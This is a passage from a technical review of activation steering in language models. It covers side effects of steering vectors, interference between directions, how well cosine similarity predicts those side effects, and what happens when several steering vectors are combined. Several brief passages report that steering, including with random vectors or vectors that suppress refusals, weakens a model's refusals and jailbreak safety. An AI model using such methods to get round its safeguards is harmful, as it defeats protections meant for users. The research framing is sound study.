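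Two variations in the experiment come close to testing for contamination and overlap. Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to the examples used to compute the vectors, but the results were similar without them. Another method makes its steering direction perpendicular to a direction for true refusal, yet safety under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. Neither the harmful requests nor overlap with that one direction fully explains the damage.

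### Changes that a score can hide

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, and steered with directions whose labels predicted their activity well. For each of 7,906 cases, a language model compared the full reports written with and without steering, and judged how much the report had changed on the target concept and how much it had changed in any other significant way.

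Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones. Each direction produced purely on-target changes in at most 11.3% of cases, and about 35% of cases showed no change. Some directions caused off-target changes in over half of the reports while hardly affecting the target. In one report, steering with a direction labelled as notifying someone of findings by telephone added a collapsed lung to the text.

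The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because "off-target" covers everything in a report except one concept, and steering can't add a finding that is already there. Some off-target changes also reflect real links between conditions. Steering one report towards fluid around the lung also added atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue that often occurs with it. Bouzid and colleagues found that most off-target changes had no such explanation. They suggest that poorly separated SAE directions or nonlinear representations may be responsible, but call this speculative.

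*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering away from social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate measures hid this difference. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, or concentrated in fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. Measuring how much the behaviours' directions overlap before and after fine-tuning would test this.

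Most of the studies above show that steering causes damage but do not record how far each steering vector overlaps with probes for the damaged behaviours, so they cannot show how much of the damage is interference. Working that out would require measuring both angles and side effects for many pairs of behaviours, as in an experiment with 67 behaviours and random vectors as controls.

### What else a steering vector contains

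More direct evidence about contamination comes from *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, in which Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) asked why some steering vectors work better than others. They built difference-of-means vectors from 38 datasets in each of six models and measured steerability by how quickly a model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, calculated as the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, divided by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models.

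To test what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in superposition. Each was the sum of a known target direction and 20 to 120 active background features, drawn from a set with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. They built a steering vector from 400 pairs of examples and measured its cosine similarity with the true direction. The ratio mainly measured how well the examples isolated the target. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with the cosine similarity, −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with coherence.

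Some background features will by chance be more active in one group of examples than in the other, and averaging 400 pairs doesn't remove these differences completely. By a rough calculation, with 20 active background features and the largest tested gap between the target's average values, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the intended direction should be about 0.85. With 120, it should be about 0.55, which makes the stray part of the vector one and a half times as long as the intended part. Using four times as many pairs would halve the stray part.

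The result for coherence is less secure because some coherence settings were impossible. With 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, coherence cannot fall below 0.042 (the Welch bound), but the lowest target was 0.04. The artificial background was unrelated to whether an example was positive or negative, so the experiment covers only accidental contamination. If every polite prompt is also longer, adding more prompts will not remove length from the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability, not side effects, so the link from a contaminated vector to damaged behaviour remains an inference.

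Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE may not reveal whether it is contaminated by other features. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) decomposed a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The result was almost the same as for a vector of zeros. The strongest latent had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zero vector, and four of the top five latents were the same.

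The encoder adds a constant to each latent to offset components that are present in every normal activation. The steering vector lacks these components because it is the difference between two groups' average activations, so the constants dominate the encoder's output. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also can't represent negative amounts of a feature. Of the latents active on either the positive or the negative prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The steering vector should reduce these latents, but an SAE gives them an activation of zero. It can also wrongly activate other latents in their place. In one case, it activated a latent that was rarely active on either group of prompts and had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a latent the steering vector should have reduced.

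The presence or absence of seemingly irrelevant latents is therefore poor evidence of whether the vector is contaminated. Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on each prompt's activations and then subtracting the results. The SAE would then receive only normal activations, and the differences could be negative, but each pair of prompts would contribute two sets of reconstruction errors.

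## Whether the angle between two directions predicts the side effect

If overlapping directions cause most side effects, the angle between two steering vectors should predict how much each disturbs the other's behaviour. In the simplest form of the additive model, where each unit feature direction is its own probe, steering with strength α shifts the reading for another behaviour by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Side effects should therefore be symmetric. If steering towards politeness raises caution, steering towards caution with the same strength should raise politeness equally. If the overlaps are random, with typical sizes near 1/√d in d dimensions, side effects should also be small and follow no common pattern.

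These predictions weaken if each feature has a probe separate from its direction. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and probes (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Each probe gives a reading of 1 on its own feature. The cosine between the directions is zero, yet steering the first feature lowers the second reading by half a unit, and steering the second raises the first reading by half a unit. If cosine fails to predict side effects, that is evidence against the simplest form of the model but not against interference in general.

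### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the predictions on 67 behaviours in three models. The behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing borderline requests. For each one, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer, at every token. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour, but they measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

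A side effect can appear only on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur, so the 96 test prompts included ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, complaints from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths that kept the text coherent, then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths in that range. This produced about 128,000 answers per steered model. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

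For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the strength range gives the change in score across that range. These changes form the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working steering vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
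| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance in side effects explained by cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| The same, for the best variant of cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Each vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average, but the number varied widely between vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The largest side effect in that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative after steering towards clearer explanations of policy.

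In all three models, about 64% of the variance in the side-effect matrix lay along a single axis from elaborate answers to terse ones. Steering towards one elaborate behaviour tended to increase others, such as giving examples and explaining prerequisites, and to reduce brevity.

Ong and colleagues also counted effective dimensions. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and the effective number of patterns is

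(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

The number of effective dimensions equals n when n patterns are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single pattern dominates. With all the measured behaviours on a common scale, the matrices had 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when their entries were shuffled. Random, unrelated overlaps would have produced a number much closer to the shuffled one.

The judge did not create this structure. On unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance in the same judge's scores. Correcting the scores for length left the main pattern in place, so the judge was not simply rewarding longer answers. Some of these effects probably reflect real dependence between behaviours, since longer answers have more room for examples and next steps. But length alone accounted for at most 19% of the variance, and nearly half of the individual side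 effects came mostly from something other than the main pattern.

The scores still depend on an automated judge. When a second language model rescored answers, its ranking was very similar to the judge's, but the one human rater, an author of the study, agreed closely enough with the judge on only four of 15 behaviours.

### What cosine gets wrong, and what it gets right

Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict the measured side effect from the cosine between two steering vectors. They left out one behaviour at a time and predicted its row and column of side effects from the rest. Whitened cosine was the best variant for the Gemma models. It first rescales the activation space so that ordinary activations vary about equally in every direction. Plain cosine was better for Qwen, so someone who had not already measured the side effects would not know which to use.

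Cosine also failed as a safety check. A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction had a weak negative correlation with its measured effect on refusal, between −0.11 and −0.22. The samples were too small to show that the true correlation is zero, but the confidence intervals ruled out correlations above 0.19. A vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction may therefore still be unsafe to add.

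Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. Cosine gives the same prediction whichever behaviour is steered, so it must get one of the two effects wrong in each of these pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Stricter tests confirmed all 39 such pairs in that model, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen. Some behaviours are easier to change than others, which could explain a difference in the size of the two effects but not in their sign.

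Asymmetry explains only part of cosine's failure to predict side effects. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal differ only in sign. The antisymmetric part accounted for 35–41% of the total squared effect, so a perfect symmetric predictor could have captured roughly 60%, far more than cosine did.

Cosine did better at predicting the sign of the side effects it expected to be largest. Among the top tenth, it gave the correct sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases in the three models. A large cosine is therefore a useful warning about the sign of a side effect, but a small cosine is weak evidence that the side effect will be small.

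### Following the vector to a later layer

The additive model in its general form compares the steering vector with a probe, not with another steering vector. Ong and colleagues built a forecast of this kind from unsteered text alone. They trained a linear probe rⱼ, four or five layers after the injection point, to predict the judge's score for behaviour j. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the injection layer. The forecast is

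⟨Wv, rⱼ⟩ = ⟨v, Wᵀrⱼ⟩.

This is the earlier leakage formula with bⱼ = Wᵀrⱼ, so the effects between two behaviours can differ in sign. The next table compares it with other methods. Each number is the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of steering a behaviour left out of the fitting.

| Prediction | Steering runs needed | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
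|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | None | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | None | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector compared directly with later probe | None | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector passed through W, then probe | None | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual shift at the later layer, then probe | The new vector | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Actual shift, then refitted probe | The new vector and all the others | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

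The forecast through W gave the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of the side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. In a matched comparison, it was only one to four percentage points more accurate than cosine on signs, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. It was clearly better than cosine at ranking a vector's side effects, and it also makes predictions for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

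Replacing the predicted shift with the real one helped noticeably only in Gemma 3 12B, so most of the error came from the probes. Refitting the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors roughly doubled the correlation in two of the models and raised it by half in the third. An inner product can rank side effects fairly well if the probe reflects how the model responds to steering. A probe trained on ordinary text captures activations that accompany a behaviour, some of which may not cause it. But refitting the probes requires the steering experiments that a forecast is supposed to replace.

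The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour being measured, which alone explained 34–49% of the variance. The choice of steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%. Some behaviours change easily under almost any steering, and no comparison of angles captures that.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found that nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects on behaviour. Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and tested them on 50 simulated tasks. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet all five, including the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask the user for help, with effects of 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. Yap concludes that the traits share one "agency axis" in behaviour, but that this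 axis is not a single direction in the activations.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the vectors act at four layers, and a cosine between vectors from different layers is hard to interpret. Only the vectors for tool use and risk-taking share a layer, where their cosine is −0.065. Second, the measure of autonomy counts a run as autonomous whenever the model doesn't ask the user a question, even if it does nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking, which had the largest effects on this measure, mainly suppressed action. The other vectors led to more action, but of different kinds. With the autonomy vector, nearly half of the model's tool calls ran code, while with a stronger push along the tool-use vector, 88% of tool calls were web searches.

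In a cleaner example, an optimiser found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors at one layer of Qwen 1.5 1.8B that all made the model write code. Perpendicular vectors can share a component along a third direction. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but both have a component of 0.71 along (1, 0). The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can all have the same cosine with a single "code" direction, up to 1/√800, or about 0.035.

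Such a small component has an effect only if the vector is long. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the code direction, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. These vectors were about three times as long as the one that started the search, and the ones tested stopped working when shortened to its length. Averages of several of the vectors also produced code once they were long enough, which is consistent with the vectors sharing a component. But the optimiser may instead have found unnatural vectors that exploit the later layers in many different ways.

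The same arithmetic applies to Yap's conclusion. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with a shared direction, so the near-zero cosines between Yap's vectors would not rule out a single direction for agency even if the vectors all acted at the same layer.

### Where overlap predicts well

Overlap predicted side effects better in the embedding layer, where a model turns each token into its first vector. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, the researchers built 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They moved a word's embedding along one axis by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms from another axis suited the word better. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind.

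The average size of these shifts rose in proportion to the cosine between the two axes, reaching about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest of three Gemma 3 models. The relationship was weaker but still clear in the two larger Gemma models, and it also appeared in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The altered embeddings passed through every layer of the model, so later processing does not always destroy the link between angle and effect. How closely the measurement matches the directions probably matters more. The researchers built the steered and measured axes in the same way, from the words that later served as the answer options, and they measured the choice of a single word. Ong and colleagues instead built their vectors from prompts that called for a behaviour, then measured properties of whole answers. Those properties can affect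 one another as the model writes.

Geometry can also predict how widely a single vector's effects spread. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered with 300 SAE directions in each of four models and counted how many SAE features moved noticeably at a later layer. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how closely the direction's nearest neighbours in the SAE aligned with it, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with that count. The additive model predicts this, since a direction with close neighbours has more large overlaps.

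The result did not fully hold in the other models. In Pythia 70M, geometric measures alone predicted the count poorly, with a correlation of 0.09. The best single predictor in both Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B was how strongly the direction would act on the output scores if it bypassed the remaining layers. Combining geometric measures with this and other statistics from unsteered text gave correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 across the four models.

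Duan then used such predictions to choose directions and tested them on new text. In Llama, the directions predicted to be clean moved 0.21 later features per unit of effect on the output, compared with 0.28 for those predicted to be messy. The relative difference was smaller in GPT-2, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia. Screening directions this way can help avoid a disruptive vector, but it does not show which behaviours the vector will disturb.

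Close neighbours can also make steering easier. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest push along an SAE direction that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Directions in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push was strongest in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55. It was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and near zero among the directions that worked in Qwen3 8B.

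Khan and colleagues suggest that a push along one direction also activates its neighbours, which helps when the neighbours promote refusal too. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered directions were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. But this may be because easily steered directions are themselves closer to refusal, which would bring their neighbours closer too. The study did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether the smaller push makes up for the wider spread to neighbouring directions.

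### Directions that cluster by meaning

Real side effects differ from the random prediction partly because related features have related directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features that seldom occur together overlap to save space, from structural interference, where the overlap represents a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week.

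In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120° apart in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Steering towards rock at α = 1 lowers the readings for paper and scissors by ½ each and leaves the coin unchanged. To find such groups in a large set of directions, they use the d-by-d matrix

F = AAᵀ = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ.

For any unit steering vector v, vᵀFv equals Σ⟨aⱼ, v⟩², the sum of the squared shifts that v causes at α = 1, including the intended one. In the example, this sum is 1.5 for rock and 2 for heads. Both numbers are eigenvalues of F. The plane is the eigenspace for 1.5, and the line is the eigenspace for 2. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they do not interfere.

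Features fall neatly into eigenspaces when the network uses its full capacity. For unit vectors, the feature capacity defined earlier is Cᵢ = 1/(aᵢᵀFaᵢ). If the directions span the space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Cᵢ ≤ aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ,

and the right-hand sides sum to d over all features. If the capacities also sum to d, every one of these inequalities must be an equality, which happens only when each aᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small networks to store 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions, and the capacities did come close to this limit. They have not tested the theory in language models.

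Eigenspaces can also fail to separate clusters. In the earlier arrangement that repeats the same d perpendicular directions, F is a multiple of the identity, so all the features share one eigenspace even though each overlaps only with its own copies.

The best evidence that a language model's directions cluster by meaning comes from the embedding study, which compared the cosines between 28 axes with a survey in which people rated 301 words on the same scales. The larger the cosine between two axes, the more closely people's ratings on those two scales tended to agree, with a correlation of 0.76. Three underlying dimensions captured 40–55% of the variance in the words' positions along the 28 axes, compared with about 11% expected if the axes were unrelated.

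Clustering can explain why side effects are larger than random overlaps would produce and why they follow a few patterns. Steering one behaviour in a cluster moves the others together. But overlaps between directions are symmetric, so clustering alone can't explain why, in some pairs, steering the first behaviour increases the second while steering the second decreases the first.

A cluster's shared direction also plays different roles in different models. It carried most of the predictive information in Qwen but obscured it in Gemma 3 12B. When Ong and colleagues removed the strongest component that their steering vectors had in common, the share of variance explained by cosine fell from 19% to 3% in Qwen but rose from 1% to 23% in Gemma.

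### Why random vectors do so little

Ong and colleagues also steered with random vectors, at 7.5 times the strength they used for real ones. Scores moved by only about 0.007 points, whereas the median significant side effect of real steering vectors was 0.20 to 0.25 points. If accidental overlaps caused most side effects, a random vector of the same length should have caused roughly as many.

Later layers may remove much of a random disturbance. In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured the change in the predicted next token. Starting from real activations, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Starting from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately. Stefan calls the flat stretches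 activation plateaus and suggests they reflect a form of error correction.

The threshold model from earlier shows how this could work. In the example with a million features, a random vector falsely activates an absent feature only at a length of about 6, while a vector along a single feature's direction activates that feature at a length just over ½. The threshold would therefore remove a random push of moderate length but let through a push of the same length along a feature's direction.

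The evidence that meaningful directions have larger effects is weaker than the evidence for plateaus. Stefan found that a push towards another real activation changed the output sooner than a push in a random direction, but later judged that differences in the baseline might explain much of this. Random vectors drawn uniformly from all directions also had much less effect than random vectors that matched the covariance of real activations, so uniform random vectors are a weak control.

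The forecasts through W offer indirect support. Ong and colleagues fitted W to ordinary text, so it mostly preserves the parts of a vector that lie along directions in which ordinary activations vary. The length of Wv predicted the overall size of a vector v's side effects, with rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. The researchers had steered the more disruptive vectors less strongly, and allowing for this lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, the first of which is no longer clearly different from zero.

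The random-vector result comes from only six measurements and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about rare large effects. Other experiments found that random vectors can weaken a model's refusals. Both results could be right, because a vector whose effect is too small to change an average score may still make a model answer a request it would otherwise have narrowly refused. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to test many random vectors with realistic covariance on prompts where the model is close to changing its answer.

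## Results of steering several behaviours at once

When several steering vectors are added together, each has its own side effects and may also weaken the intended effects of the others. Published experiments have combined between two and ten behaviours, using different methods to combine the vectors. The method determines how strongly each behaviour is steered, so steering with four vectors may fail for different reasons in different studies.

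### Four ways to combine vectors

The simplest method adds all s vectors at one layer. If each has length α and every pair has the same cosine c, the sum has length

α√(s + s(s − 1)c).

The first term under the root comes from the vectors' lengths and the second from their overlaps. The sum has length α√s if the vectors are perpendicular and αs if they all point the same way. For four vectors of length 2, these lengths are 4 and 8.

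A second method averages the vectors by dividing their sum by s. A third rescales the sum to a total length fixed in advance, which the behaviours share. The fourth adds each vector at a different layer, so no layer receives an addition longer than α. But the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so they still accumulate unless later layers remove them.

The last column below assumes that the vectors are perpendicular and that each is its own probe.

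| Method | Length added, perpendicular vectors | Length added, aligned vectors | Push on each behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at one layer | α√s | αs | α |
| Average | α/√s | α | α/s |
| Fixed total length α | α | α | α/√s |
| One vector per layer | Up to α√s in total | Up to αs in total | α |

Averaging four perpendicular vectors gives each behaviour only a quarter of the push it would get alone, so steering may be weak even if the vectors do not interfere.

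Perpendicular steering vectors can also weaken each other when each is added at full strength, because of the rescaling described earlier. With ten features already active, steering two behaviours at α = 2 lowers each steered reading by 12% compared with steering one, and steering four lowers it by 27%.

### Combining traits and writing styles

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) describes an early attempt to steer several behaviours at once. The study merged the behaviours' vectors in eight ways, including weighted and unweighted sums and averages, and added the result at one layer. According to the summary in *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), all eight methods steered less reliably than the individual vectors. Some suppressed one of the behaviours entirely, and some made the model's output degenerate.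 Adding each vector at a different layer worked better.

In a larger study of style, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhetorical questions, formal tone and emojis, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they searched layers and multipliers from about 1 to 5 for the combination that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then steered with pairs of traits and had a language model score the answers.

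Steering one trait at a time gave an average expression score of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. Steering two at once lowered the average by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and method. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
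| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first two methods overlap because both kept each trait's own layer and full multiplier when the traits had different best layers. Tuning each trait alone had favoured multipliers close to the point where the model's output becomes incoherent. Adding a second vector at full strength could then easily push the model past that point, however well the two directions were separated.

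The unit-vector methods steer much less strongly. Each multiplies the average of the unit vectors by a fixed strength, twice the mean length of the trait vectors at that layer. With two traits, each vector is therefore added at about its natural length, the bottom of the range searched for single traits. With four, each is added at about half that length. This would explain why expression fell as Subbiah and colleagues added more traits, while coherence stayed high and even rose.

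One trait often dominated the other. With unit vectors at layer 20, the first trait averaged 63.0 and the second 49.7 in Qwen, compared with 55.8 and 42.6 in Llama. These averages may understate the imbalance within pairs, because pairs in which the first trait scores higher offset pairs in which the second does.

To test combinations of up to four traits, the researchers switched the model's tasks to writing emails and summaries, and scored trait expression from −2 to 2. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below. Some of this loss has causes other than combining vectors. The sets included traits that were poorly expressed even when steered alone, such as rhyme and screenplay format, and many single vectors had less effect on the new tasks.

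Wicaksana and colleagues compared averaging the steering vectors with adding each one at its own fixed layer. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B towards three or four undesirable traits at once, such as power-seeking or flattery, and measured how quickly each trait's score rose with the steering multiplier. Separate layers gave the steeper rise in only 17 of 28 comparisons, even though averaging reduces each vector's strength to a third or a quarter. Their own method, which chooses each vector's layer anew at every token, did best in 21 of the 28. But it also steers the prompt at every layer, so part of its advantage may come from intervening more.

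### Combining language, length and format

Steering can control two behaviours at once with the right layers and strengths. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for the output language and for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at a layer where it had worked well alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added a language vector of length 4 at layer 6 and a conciseness vector of length 6 at layer 14. If the two are perpendicular and nothing removes the first before layer 14, their combined length is 7.2, within the range of up to 8 they had tested for single vectors.

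Each combination was scored on the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answer. Together, the language and length vectors could produce short answers in the right language, but on average they did worse than asking for both in the prompt, and results varied widely between languages. Combining the language vector with one that suppresses refusals beat prompting in all four models, and so did combining all three vectors. However, prompting was a weak baseline in the three-way test because the models often refused the harmful requests.

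The vectors for the three behaviours were nearly perpendicular in most layers. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this made the two harder to combine. They conjecture that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well.

The evidence for this is weak. The overlap was positive, which in the additive model means that each vector strengthens the other's effect. It was also larger for languages that need more tokens, which suggests a measurement problem. The researchers measured length in tokens, so an answer in such a language would score as less concise than an equally brief answer in English. Layer and strength had clearer effects. At the latest layer tested, for example, the language vectors hardly worked at any strength.

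Summing vectors at one layer failed almost completely in a stricter test. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, used this as a baseline for their own method in Qwen3 8B. They chose requirements that a program can check, such as answering in French, in 10 to 50 words or in lower case. For each requirement, they multiplied a difference-of-means vector by three and added it at layer 10. An answer succeeded only if it met every requirement. The table gives results for two groups of combinations, the second of which was harder.

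| Method | Two behaviours, easier group | Two, harder group | Three, easier group | Three, harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |

Even the successful steered answers averaged only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so steering had probably damaged the text in general. Radevski and colleagues do not report how often this baseline succeeded with one behaviour. If each vector alone worked 13% of the time, both would work together about 1.7% of the time even without interference. An exact word range may also be a poor target for a fixed vector, since meeting it requires tracking how much text has already been written.

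### From one attribute to ten

The method that steers the most behaviours in these experiments trains its interventions. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each attribute its own small set of perpendicular directions, plus a set that all attributes share. A small network sets the strength of each direction for a given activation. This method is more flexible than adding fixed vectors.

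The method was trained on one to ten attributes together in Llama 3 8B. Each attribute's result for a given group size is an average over five random choices of the other attributes. The table shows four of the ten attributes and the total number of dimensions the intervention used.

| Attributes steered | Truthfulness | Accuracy on a bias test | Win rate for following instructions | Maths accuracy | Dimensions used |
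|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.55% | 0.608 | 0.12 | 70.32% | 0 |
| 1 | 43.54% | 0.648 | 0.35 | 75.21% | 4 |
| 3 | 39.57% | 0.647 | 0.37 | 73.71% | 12 |
| 5 | 38.74% | 0.625 | 0.26 | 72.35% | 17 |
| 7 | 38.47% | 0.623 | 0.14 | 71.97% | 20 |
| 10 | 36.88% | 0.592 | 0.08 | 70.05% | 24 |

Most attributes scored best when steered in groups of one to three. With seven steered together, all ten attributes still scored better than in the unsteered model, though some only barely. With all ten steered together, five scored no better than without steering.

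Jiang and colleagues also measure interference, which they define as the average drop from each attribute's best score. This measure includes any loss of performance, whatever the cause. Interference rises faster and faster as they add attributes. They say the loss occurs because dominant attributes, such as refusal and style, take over the shared directions.

Ten attributes used only 24 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so it had not run out of perpendicular directions. But the number of dimensions per attribute fell from 4 to 2.4, and a single training run had to balance ten goals. Either change could lower the scores even if the features did not overlap.

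A controlled experiment also shows that fixed vectors can fail without superposition. In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) used a small artificial classification task in which each input has several labels. They varied the number of features per dimension, the number of attributes steered and the number of values an attribute could take. Steering vectors performed worse as any of these increased. More flexible interventions, which also use projections, got worse only when training data was scarce, though steering vectors usually outperformed them in that case.

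Krasheninnikov and Krueger did not test language models, and they state that their setup does not model features in superposition or with continuous values. The experiment therefore can't measure how much interference superposition causes. Steering still got worse with more attributes, so such a decline is not proof of superposition.

Fixed vectors likely fail partly because the right vector to add can depend on the starting activation. If an attribute has three values at the corners of a triangle, moving to one corner takes a different vector from each of the other two. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* uses the same kind of task to test a method whose added vector depends linearly on the current activation. The method outperformed fixed vectors when the activation space was constrained.

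### Two sources of collapse

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) argues that combined steering collapses for two independent reasons: activations leave their normal range, and overlapping directions damp each other. Deng built vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism in Qwen3.5 4B and added all three at twelve consecutive layers. The vectors were far from perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. Three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 have a sum of length 2.8, compared with 3 if they were aligned and 1.7 if they were perpendicular.

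To test the first cause, Deng measured the activation's length at every layer. With all three vectors added, the length peaked at 3.4 times its normal value. The probability of the most likely next word fell from 43% to 11%, so the output depended much less on the context.

To examine the second cause, Deng added each vector alone and then all three together and measured the cosine between the final activation and each direction. The cosines were 0.64–0.66 for single vectors and 0.38–0.43 for the combination. Deng concludes that the directions' shared part accumulates while the parts unique to each direction are suppressed.

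However, a simple calculation does not support this explanation. Suppose the original activation is perpendicular to all three directions, and one vector alone gives a cosine of 0.65. Adding three such vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 should raise each cosine to about 0.86, because each vector also pushes along the others. If the three vectors split the original strength equally, each cosine should fall only to about 0.58. Something in the later layers must have reduced the alignment further, possibly the general breakdown that the first test revealed. The second test did not hold the activation's length constant, so it does not isolate the effect of overlap.

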